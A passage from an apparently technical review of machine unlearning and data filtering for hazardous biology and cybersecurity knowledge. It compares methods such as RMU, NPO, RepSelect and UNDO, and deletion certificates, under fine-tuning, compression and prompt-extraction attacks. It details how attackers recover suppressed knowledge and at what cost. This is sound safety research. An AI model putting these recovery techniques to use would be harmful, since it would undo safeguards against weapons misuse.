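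The calculation probably overstates the danger because rounding also enlarges some changes. If unlearning moves every weight by 1/380 of the gap between levels, and the weights are spread evenly across that gap, about one weight in 380 crosses a midpoint and jumps by the whole gap. A model with eight billion weights would have about 21 million such jumps, which on average add up to the original change.

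Sadhu and colleagues also propose a method that changes only a few layers and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. A model treated this way answered 43.0% of the biology questions correctly before compression and 39.0% afterwards, and its MMLU score fell by only three points. Compression did not undo the forgetting, but a model that scores 39% still has a good part of the knowledge.

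### Robust because unchanged, or because broken

A method can withstand an attack for reasons unrelated to removing knowledge. An attacker has nothing to restore if unlearning barely changed the model, and may have too little to build on if unlearning badly damaged it. Sadhu and colleagues found examples of both. Across many experiments, the methods that survived compression had lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by only 1.6 points on average. When they applied one of these methods more aggressively to Llama-3.1-8B, the model scored 23.0% on biology both before and after compression, but its MMLU score was 20.0%.

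MMLU can also miss damage, because few of its questions are close to the forgotten topic. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) therefore extended WMDP into a benchmark called WMDP++, adding 100 safe questions in each field that are as technical as the hazardous ones and cover neighbouring topics. They also ran a set of extraction attacks on each model and reported the highest accuracy any of them achieved. Some of these attacks use only prompts, and at least one uses the weights to search for a better prompt, but none changes the weights. The table gives their biology results for Llama-3-8B.

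| Method | Asked directly | Strongest extraction attack | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69.1% | not tested | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

The RMU and SimNPO models score almost equally low when asked directly about hazardous biology. Attacks recover most of the knowledge that SimNPO suppressed, but little of what RMU did. But the RMU model answers only 26% of the safe questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options, and its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. It resists extraction of hazardous biology partly because it has lost advanced biology in general. The damage was smaller on Zephyr-7B, where the strongest attack reached 36.4% accuracy, MMLU fell by about one point, and the score on safe questions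 dropped from 98% to 47%.

GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions, and a human expert checked only those on cybersecurity, so some of the biology questions may be poor. But the original Llama model got all 100 right, so poor questions can't easily explain a fall to 26%.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for the same problems inside the model. They measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, before and after unlearning, on three kinds of text: hazardous, harmless text from the same field, and general. Their tool, TRIAGE, then assigns the unlearned model to one of four classes:

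- No-op: sensitivity changed by less than 1.5% on every kind of text.
- Globally destructive: general text changed at least three quarters as much as text from the hazardous field.
- Partially localized: hazardous text changed more than harmless text from the same field.
- Collateral dominant: harmless text from the same field changed at least as much as hazardous text.

Of twelve unlearning methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, three turned out to be no-ops. For two of these, sensitivity on hazardous text changed by 0.03%. A tester who reported only how much an attack raised the score could easily rate such a method as highly robust, because the attack would have little lost knowledge to restore.

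RMU counts as partially localized, with changes of 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on harmless text from the same field and 0.24% on general text. A variant called Adaptive-RMU counts as collateral dominant, with changes of 6.43% on hazardous text and 6.62% on harmless text from the field. The margin of error on the harmless figures is more than a percentage point, so the two methods may not differ. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, is a simpler and more informative measure. RMU made it about 10,000 times higher on hazardous text and about 100 times higher on harmless text from the same field, but left it unchanged on general text. The rise on harmless text fits the poor scores on safe questions in WMDP++.

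Ataee and Triantafillou note that a large change in sensitivity doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. TRIAGE can therefore detect a method that had no effect, but it can't certify that a method removed the knowledge.

### Defences that hold up better

The record of broken defences doesn't show that unlearning must fail. Sondej and Yang think the usual methods fail because they damage general concepts along with the targeted facts. In a small Llama model, they compared the weight changes that would unlearn different statements. The change for "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped by 84% with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid", because both depend on the same ideas about capitals and countries. An attacker who fine-tunes on any text that uses those ideas repairs them, and the facts come back too.

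Fifty of their unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. In each run, they noted when the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning and attacked the final model. The attack mostly reversed what the model had unlearned after that point, but not what it had unlearned before.

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, which Xiao and colleagues later built on, filters these general concepts out of each weight change. They tested it with the held-out design, assuming access to the weights. It lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best rival method on WMDP biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are hard to interpret because the rivals barely lowered accuracy at all. For example, a 40-point drop is 80 times as large as a half-point drop. Sondej and Yang give absolute figures for a weaker version without extra training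 to protect other abilities, which left accuracy after the attack at 51% for biology and 41% for cybersecurity.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), a successor by an overlapping team, is more impressive. It computes one large weight change from the whole forget set, weakens the 512 strongest directions of that change and applies what remains. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 34% of a simulated attacker's weight change, counting only the directions the paper analysed. The figure was 33% to 41% for existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. RepSelect therefore makes most of its changes where ordinary fine-tuning has less effect.

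The main attack fine-tuned the unlearned model on sentences about half of 189 WMDP biology questions and tested it on the other half. The score was the average probability that the model gave to each successive piece of the right answer. The table compares RepSelect with NPO, the best of the older methods in this test.

| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
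| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| 4-bit compression | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

Small differences in the probability of each piece matter because the probabilities multiply. For an answer of five pieces, a model that gives each piece 16.8% is about 1,700 times as likely to produce the whole answer as one that gives each piece 3.8%. RepSelect also resisted an extraction test in which the attacker puts five solved questions before each new one. The NPO model's score rose from 13.9% to 51.1%, almost matching the original model's 51.7%, while the RepSelect model's score stayed at about 0.1%. General abilities barely declined, with MMLU falling from 64.0% to 63.8%.

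An average of 3.8% could also hide some complete recoveries, since the model would average about that if it regained three or four of the 95 tested answers perfectly and lost all the others. The models differed less in their freely written answers than in the probabilities. After the attack, the RepSelect model's answers contained 16.9% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for NPO. Some of that overlap must come from common words.

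The comparison also favours methods that cause little disruption. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on ordinary text had shifted by a small fixed amount, and by then the older methods had barely begun to remove the knowledge. That limit is reasonable for a usable product, and when Sondej and colleagues loosened it, the older methods still stayed above 11%. They also tuned every method against the fine-tuning attack used for the reported results, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

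They designed two further attacks in which the attacker knows how RepSelect works and trains the model only in the weaker directions. The results were 2.3% and 2.7%, lower than for ordinary fine-tuning. They read this as a sign that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage. But an informed attacker can always use ordinary fine-tuning instead, so the result shows only that these two attacks were poorly designed.

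A small theorem supports the method. It assumes that the attacker's weight change is exactly proportional to the one computed from the forget set, and that unlearning avoids the strongest directions completely. Under these assumptions, the overlap between the attack and the unlearned directions equals the share of the weight change that lies outside the strongest directions. If the strongest directions hold 95% of the change, measured by squared size, only 5% of the attack can interfere with the unlearning. Attackers can train in other ways, so the theorem limits only this kind of attack.

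The larger gap is between these experiments and a company's claim about biological weapons. Sondej and colleagues built their forget set by paraphrasing the facts behind all 189 questions, including the questions they later tested. They show that a developer who can list the dangerous facts can remove many of them durably, but nobody has a complete list. In the earlier paper, Sondej and Yang estimate that real safety in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would have to write those facts down, and publishing the list would be dangerous.

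### What a passed test covers

The result of an attack test can depend on a single choice by the tester. Rosati and colleagues attacked each model at five learning rates. At the slowest rate, the TAR model's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. Anyone who had tried only that rate would have reported that TAR works. At the other four rates, its score passed 60% within about 130 steps.

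Similar attacks can also give very different results when different teams run them. Łucki and colleagues used an optimized prefix to raise the score of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 53.9%. Diamant and colleagues included the same kind of search among their attacks, but none of them raised an RMU version of Zephyr-7B above 36.4%. SimNPO was the second weakest of the five methods under Diamant and colleagues' attacks on Llama-3-8B, at 60.1%. Yet it was among the strongest in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), where an automated search for prompts raised its score only from 22% to 33%, even though the search had access to the right answers. The teams may not have attacked identical models, but a regulator who saw only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion.

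Unlearning in one language may leave gaps in others that are easy to overlook. Sondej and Yang found that the weight change that unlearns the capital of France in English overlapped by about half with the change for the same fact in German or Spanish, but by only 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. They conclude that a developer would have to repeat the unlearning in other languages. If so, a model unlearned only in English could pass every English test and still answer in Russian.

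More testing helps, but testers don't choose their attacks at random from all possible attacks, so 300 failed attacks don't give the kind of bound that 300 randomly chosen questions do. The attacks in these studies also use little compute. Sondej and colleagues ran each attack for ten passes through fewer than 300 sentences on a single GPU, and a state weapons programme could use far more compute.

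A developer who keeps the weights private can repeat the tests whenever someone publishes a better attack, and withdraw the model if it fails. After an open release, the model has to withstand attacks that people design years later.

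## Would a model that never saw the data lack the knowledge?

A deletion certificate covers future attacks too, because it limits how much an unlearned model can differ in any property from a model retrained without the forget set. If p is the chance that the retrained model could help someone make a weapon, the certificate guarantees that the chance for the unlearned model is at most e^ε·p + δ. A better proof can make ε and δ smaller, but it can't change p, which depends on what a model learns from the retain set.

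### Deletion is about records

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for data deletion, and they start from what would count as success. A deletion request identifies specific records, and a model retrained without them shows what the result should be. A request to forget how to make bombs identifies no records and provides no such model for comparison. Someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and two careful developers could decide differently.

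By this standard, WMDP doesn't test unlearning, because it doesn't specify a subset of the training data to delete or involve a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues therefore classify it as a measure of capability suppression. A lower score on WMDP counts as better, at least down to the level of guessing, whereas the target in a deletion test is the retrained model's score. If the retrained model scores 45%, a model that scores 25% after unlearning has missed the target by 20 points.

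Matching a retrained model can also require more than not answering questions about the deleted records. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model plausibly gained from the forget set but that extends beyond the examples in it. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematics solutions that it had no right to use, and later has to unlearn them. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, it must lose that improvement too, because a retrained model would not have it. A model could pass a simple test by refusing to answer those particular problems and still keep the improvement. Another example is poisoned data, where an attacker plants a few records that make the model misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. A true deletion would remove this response, but Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning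 methods often failed to remove it.

By the same reasoning, an unlearned model should keep any capability it would have gained without the forget set. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set if the information also appears in the remaining data, and they think a correctly unlearned model should then answer them too. A developer who wants the model not to answer, whatever the remaining data contain, needs a different guarantee.

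This account of what the theorems prove is convincing, and it weakens the case for using them to support the company's claim. A model could have a perfect deletion certificate and still contain all the knowledge in the forget set. The certificate would support a safety claim only if the developer had chosen a forget set large enough that a model trained on the remaining data would be harmless.

### Knowledge without a forget set

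Choosing such a set is hard because hazardous knowledge doesn't come in separate records. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer can leave a particular paper on virus design out of the training data, but not a general concept such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule. The model forms the concept from patterns across many documents, and no list of documents corresponds to it. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks when describing retraining, because it directly removes only information that somebody can find in the data.

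Barez and colleagues describe a range of unlearning targets, some harder to trace to training examples than others. The easiest is the effect of particular records. General knowledge from many documents is harder, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still. The hardest are abilities that no particular examples taught, which arise when a model combines basic skills such as understanding language and reasoning. Making a weapon could draw on the whole range. One step might come from a single published method, while working out why an experiment failed takes general scientific skill. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it has left.

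Experiments show that language models can infer at least simple facts that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model could infer censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. The researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each gave the distance or direction from the labelled city to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the labelled city. Afterwards, the model could often name the city or its country and describe a common local food, without seeing any of the distances again. In other tasks, models learned a coin's bias from the results of single tosses, or learned to write down a function from separate input-output pairs.

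The inference was unreliable, especially for the smaller model and for more complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted, and current models are much stronger than either. But the city task is easier than working out a dangerous method. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, while a model with no knowledge of a method would have to discover it.

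Models can also learn from fragments that a developer would hardly notice. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned basic French from short quotations in otherwise English documents. They add that some training text improves a capability without containing the relevant knowledge. A filter that looks for medical facts would miss such text, and so would a person compiling a forget set.

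These findings make it unsafe to assume that p is small, but they don't show that it is large. The direct way to find out is to remove a broad category of documents, train a model on the rest and test it.

### The nearest thing to a measured reference

O'Brien and colleagues did this for the biology that WMDP covers. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific and instructional text. They trained one model on all the data and others on filtered versions.

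O'Brien and colleagues built the filter by having a language model extract key terms from WMDP's biology corpus. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version passed flagged documents in the final phase to a second model, which assessed their meaning and restored some. This version removed 4.96% of the documents in the final phase. The researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so they must have removed many harmless documents as well.

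The removed documents are the forget set, and this model is the retrained reference for it. The set contains 8.42 million documents for every 100 million in the main phase, more than 300 times as many as the WMDP corpus. Stability bounds that add up record by record are useless at this size. Under the plain version of Ullah's method, the bound for deleting 8.42% of the records is 0.0842 times the number of records drawn during training, so it reaches 1 after 12 draws, however large the dataset is. Looseness in the bound is only part of the reason, since 12 random draws would include at least one of the deleted documents about 65% of the time.

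When O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with the best existing safeguards. Their general abilities outside biology showed no clear decline.

These results are evidence against the worry that a model will reconstruct whatever a developer removes. At this size, the models didn't recover the tested facts from the documents that remained after filtering, which were more than 90% of the original set. But many WMDP questions test specific findings, which are the hardest to infer from textbooks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, and poorly for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. The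 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data give rise to capabilities.

The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the model trained on unfiltered data passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, where several current open models score around 80%. A 6.9-billion-parameter model's failure to piece together a dangerous method from harmless sources is only modest evidence that a much larger model would fail too.

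### How long ignorance lasts

The filtered models' most impressive result was their resistance to further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the WMDP biology corpus in two passes totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and they resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore any of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the best safeguards that developers add after training. This is what one would expect if the filtered models never had the knowledge, because harmless text can restore knowledge that a model has learned to suppress but can't supply biology that the text doesn't contain.

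However, resistance depends on what the attacker supplies. When Rosati and colleagues later fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model directly on WMDP questions, the filtered one took only slightly longer to learn the answers. A model can still be taught knowledge it never saw, and a certificate can't make an unlearned model much harder to teach than its reference.

An attacker who has the right documents wouldn't find that very hard. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps are not many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think suitable data would be harder to get, since even WMDP, which contains only substitutes for dangerous material, was expensive to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter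 would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had the data. One fine-tuning run takes about 10 hours on a single high-end processor, at about $5 an hour. They assume the full run is enough to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant up to that point, so the true cost may be somewhat higher.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a gold standard for removing a capability, under which restoring it should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. A filtered model meets this standard by construction. But if creating the capability costs $100, a model can meet the standard and still offer little protection once its weights are public. A perfect deletion certificate has the same limitation, because its reference is a model that was never trained on the deleted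 data.

An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, because they could still use facts they hadn't learned in training. An AI system with a search tool can find such documents itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document gains little from a model that merely repeats it. This is reasonable for single facts, but a model that can explain and combine several papers may still help somebody who couldn't follow them alone.

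Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped the filtered models from using the summaries. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summary. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes confining hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can later remove, predicts that this method will have the same weakness to information in the prompt. A deletion certificate would not help either, because it allows the certified model to use the summary as well as the retrained reference can.

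### Whether larger models need less

A developer who could afford to train the reference model for a frontier model would release it instead of using unlearning. When retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest using an openly stated substitute, such as a smaller-scale retraining study. Such a study is useful for safety only if larger models don't infer much more from the same filtered data. Two recent studies trained models of different sizes to see how the effect of filtering changes with model size.

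Rathi and Radford filtered medical knowledge out of training data as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while trying to keep related biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of the computing used in training. To match the largest phrase-filtered model, it would need less than a 7,000th. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

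Over this range, larger models did not make up for the missing data. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous capability from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. Filters always miss some passages. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of words, and when they deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective.

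Their comparison with unlearning is less favourable to document filtering than O'Brien's. They attacked each 1.8-billion-weight model by fine-tuning it on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The attack needed only 1.5 times as many tokens against document filtering as against RMU, the standard unlearning method, but 13 times as many against phrase removal. One likely reason for the difference from O'Brien's result is that O'Brien's strong filter discarded anything suspicious, while the document filter here balanced missed documents against needless removals. How well the reference model resists fine-tuning therefore depends a good deal on what the developer includes in the forget set.

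Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models openly, and some already leave viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard. The team trained models of a common design, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their filters ranged from one that removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and anything closely related to them.

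Here too, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Each model's score is the rank correlation between its predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 (36% as much) when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. Scores on non-viral proteins rose about equally in both cases.

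The remaining 36% directly measures what a model learns about a topic from other data, and further training on permitted data can increase it. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning still scored 0.091 higher. But when they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the model's performance on the other families hardly changed, which suggests that most of what these models learn about a family comes from that family's own sequences.

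The filter's effect also varied widely between viral families. Retroviruses account for about three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences, and they are the only family for which its predictions of mutation effects clearly got worse. A developer who reported only the average could give the impression that the filter had worked on every family.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. At the paper's price of $4 an hour for a processor, the most expensive recovery cost about $1 for the model with 150 million weights, $14 for the one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for the one with 3 billion. Between the two larger models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, recovery for a model 300 times the size of the largest would cost about $14,000 to $24,000, which would deter some individuals but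 not a state. This is a long extrapolation, and it leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is small for proteins because most of the sequences are public.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. Part of the difference may arise because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

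Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once. This is a limitation for a certificate because p is a probability over training runs. If a single run produces a model without the knowledge, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below 95%. Broad knowledge probably varies little between runs, which would make the practical uncertainty smaller, but a developer would need some evidence of this low variation before estimating p.

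### Same outputs, different weights

If a filtered model is safe enough, a developer might try to turn an existing model into a copy of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether copying the filtered model's outputs is enough. They used models small enough to train from scratch, so they had a true reference, which they call the oracle.

In one experiment, the original model had 100 million weights and learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but learned only from the English. Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to imitate the oracle on both languages. They used distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities for each next token. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

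KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that the oracle gives to token x and Q(x) is the imitator's. If the oracle gives two tokens 50% each and the imitator gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. It is zero only if the two models agree exactly. During training it fell almost to zero, so the imitator behaved like a model that had never seen Korean.

Lee and colleagues also trained a new model with random weights to imitate the same oracle. They then fine-tuned the oracle and both imitators on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The imitator previously trained on Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it, while the one that started from random weights learned it at almost the oracle's speed. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the skills to remove and addition and subtraction as the skills to keep, gave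 the same result.

Because both imitators had nearly the same outputs, the difference must lie in their weights. Rosati's two-weight model is a simple example of this. Two versions of it gave identical outputs, but only one could relearn. Similarly, the first imitator seems to have kept most of what it had learned about Korean, with training changing only how it used that knowledge.

This is a serious problem for any guarantee that covers only outputs, at least for open weights. Even if a model answered every question exactly as a safe model does, that would not show that it is equally safe after fine-tuning. The problem also exposes a gap in the looser definitions of deletion. Yoon and colleagues allow a developer to measure the distance from the retrained model in either weights or behaviour, and on a purely behavioural measure the first imitator would count as having unlearned Korean.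 They also recommend checking whether fine-tuning revives the knowledge more easily than in the retrained model, which is a stricter test than their definition.

Certified unlearning in Guo's sense does rule out the first imitator. It compares the probabilities that unlearning and retraining produce a model in each possible set, including the set of models that relearn Korean within, say, 50 steps. If unlearning nearly always produces a model in that set and retraining almost never does, the definition cannot hold for small ε and δ.

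A model can relearn like the oracle without having weights numerically close to the oracle's. The second imitator did so even though it started from its own random weights and probably ended far from the oracle, since networks can implement the same function with many different sets of weights. In these experiments, how a model relearned depended on whether its weights carried anything over from the earlier training on Korean.

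### Starting again, in part

The result suggests a practical method. A developer first suppresses the unwanted capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the suppressed model into a new one with random weights. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The distilled models always relearned the capability more slowly than the suppressed ones, and some came close to the oracle. The suppression has to work well, however, because any unwanted capability that remains in the outputs can pass to the new model. In the arithmetic test, RMU left accuracy lower on addition and subtraction, and higher on the skills it was meant to remove, than the best method did, and distillation then helped less.

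Distilling into a completely new model costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a partial reset, which they call UNDO. It replaces the suppressed weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, α sets how far to move towards a fresh start, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the model to imitate the suppressed version. A larger α made relearning slower but required more repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge every document.

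UNDO resembles the noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues, which also damages the weights and then repairs them. Their proof requires enough noise to hide the starting weights. UNDO uses much less noise, which helps preserve the model but means that UNDO provides no certificate.

The saving is also less clear on a real language model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and tested it on WMDP. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, so the reset multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of fine-tuning attack. But it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 4.88 points, and some other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which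 used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. A large developer could run a longer repair, but that would bring the total compute closer to what training the reference itself requires.

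## What a certificate would promise against relearning

Lee and colleagues tested UNDO against seven kinds of fine-tuning attack, so another kind could still defeat it. A valid certificate over a model's weights would cover every kind, because certified unlearning has the post-processing property of differential privacy.

### Why later training can't weaken a certificate

Post-processing is anything someone does to the finished weights, such as compressing them or training them further. If two procedures produce nearly indistinguishable models, applying the same processing to both can't make them easier to tell apart. If fine-tuning did expose a difference, it would be a way of telling the original weights apart, and the certificate already limits how well any method can do that.

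The proof is short. Treat the attack as a recipe g that turns one set of weights into another, and let W be the set of models that answer the hazardous questions. Let T be the set of all weights that g turns into a member of W. The attack succeeds exactly when it starts from weights in T, so

Pr[g(unlearned) ∈ W] = Pr[unlearned ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(reference) ∈ W] + δ.

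The certificate holds for every set of models, so it holds for T, even though nobody could list T's members. If the attack is partly random, for example in the order of its training data, the inequality holds for each random outcome and therefore on average.

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) says of differential privacy that no algorithm that receives only the output can undo the protection. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) uses this property to show that later fine-tuning does not weaken an unlearning guarantee, and Koloskova and colleagues rely on it when they repair their noisy networks with ordinary fine-tuning. The property also applies to an attacker's fine-tuning.

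The inequality still holds if the attacker has the forget set, because g can be a procedure that trains on the deleted documents. But g has to start from the certified weights alone, so the inequality doesn't cover an attacker who kept a copy of the original model or stole the developer's training logs. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* states the property for methods that store nothing about the training data except the model.

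A certificate that covers only a model's outputs limits what someone can learn by training a new model on those outputs, but not what they can do by fine-tuning the original model's weights, as Lee's experiment with Korean showed.

### Working out the bound

If a particular attack succeeds on a reference model with probability p, it succeeds on an unlearned model with probability at most e^ε·p + δ. When p is 1%, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit is 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%.

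With ε = 5, the formula gives a limit of 148%, which rules nothing out. The certificate also holds with the two models exchanged, which gives a slightly better limit. The attack fails on 99% of reference models, so it must fail on at least 0.99/148, or about 0.7%, of unlearned ones. It could still succeed on up to 99.3% of them, so ε = 5 gives almost no protection in practice.

The table gives the highest success rate that the certificate allows, using whichever direction is stricter, with δ = 0.00001.

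| Success on reference models | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 27.2% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 81.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |

The bound also applies to the speed of relearning. Suppose we count an attack as successful if it raises a model's WMDP biology score to 60% within 1,000 training steps. If only 1% of reference models reach that score in time, then at most 2.7% of unlearned models can when ε = 1. The same bound holds for 100 steps or 100,000, though the reference models' success rate, p, will differ. Unlike Rosati and colleagues' work on curvature, the certificate limits how quickly an attacker can succeed, but only relative to the reference models.

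An attacker who tries a hundred recipes on the same weights and keeps the best result is following one longer recipe, so ε and δ stay the same, and p becomes the chance that at least one of the hundred recipes works on a reference model.

All of these percentages describe repeated runs of training and unlearning, but a company normally releases the model from one run. If that model is among the 2.7% on which an attack works, the attack may work every time for everyone who downloads it.

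### Each attack has its own p

For an attacker who trains long enough on the right virology papers, p is close to 100%. For weaker attacks, p depends on what the developer deleted. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models suggest that p can be low even for a fairly serious attack, but their filter removed far more documents than the WMDP biology corpus contains.

A developer who deleted only the WMDP corpora could end up with a much higher p. *SHRED* (2026) searches these corpora for words from the benchmark's correct answers, counting only words of at least seven characters and excluding very common ones. It finds at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers.

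This test is crude because an answer made up only of short words counts as missing from the corpus, and a single shared word such as "protein" counts as a match. *SHRED* notes that many of the matches are coincidences and concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge outside the corpora. A model retrained without those documents might therefore answer such questions when simply asked.

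The developer could lower p by applying a suppression method such as RMU after the certified step. The guarantee still holds after post-processing, so the bound would then compare the released model with a reference that had received the same treatment. However, the developer would have to know how well suppression works on the reference, which the certificate doesn't show.

### What happens as the forget set grows

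The bound above assumes that ε and δ cover the whole forget set. The TV bound of Ullah and colleagues is instead ρ for a single record and kρ for k records.

If a developer's training is ρ-TV-stable and the developer leaves the model unchanged after a request to delete k records, an attack's success rate is at most p + kρ, where p is its success rate against a model trained without those records. With ρ = 0.0001, the bound for 100 records is one percentage point above p. For 10,000 records, it is 100 points above p, so it no longer limits the success rate. For the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology corpus, it is about 245 points above p.

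A differential privacy guarantee weakens even faster, because the number of records multiplies ε, which is an exponent. Suppose ε is 0.001 for one document, a very strong guarantee. The factor e^ε is then 2.7 for 1,000 documents, 148 for 5,000, and about 42 billion for the whole WMDP biology corpus.

Ullah's full method, which retrains when its check fails, stays exact for any number of deletions, so a relearning attack succeeds with probability exactly p. However, retraining becomes more likely as deletions accumulate. For k changes to the data, the probability of retraining is at most 2kρ in the plain version and kρ√T/4 in the noisy one, where T is the number of training steps. With ρ = 0.0001, this upper limit reaches 100% at 5,000 deletions in the plain version and at 400 in the noisy one if training takes 10,000 steps.

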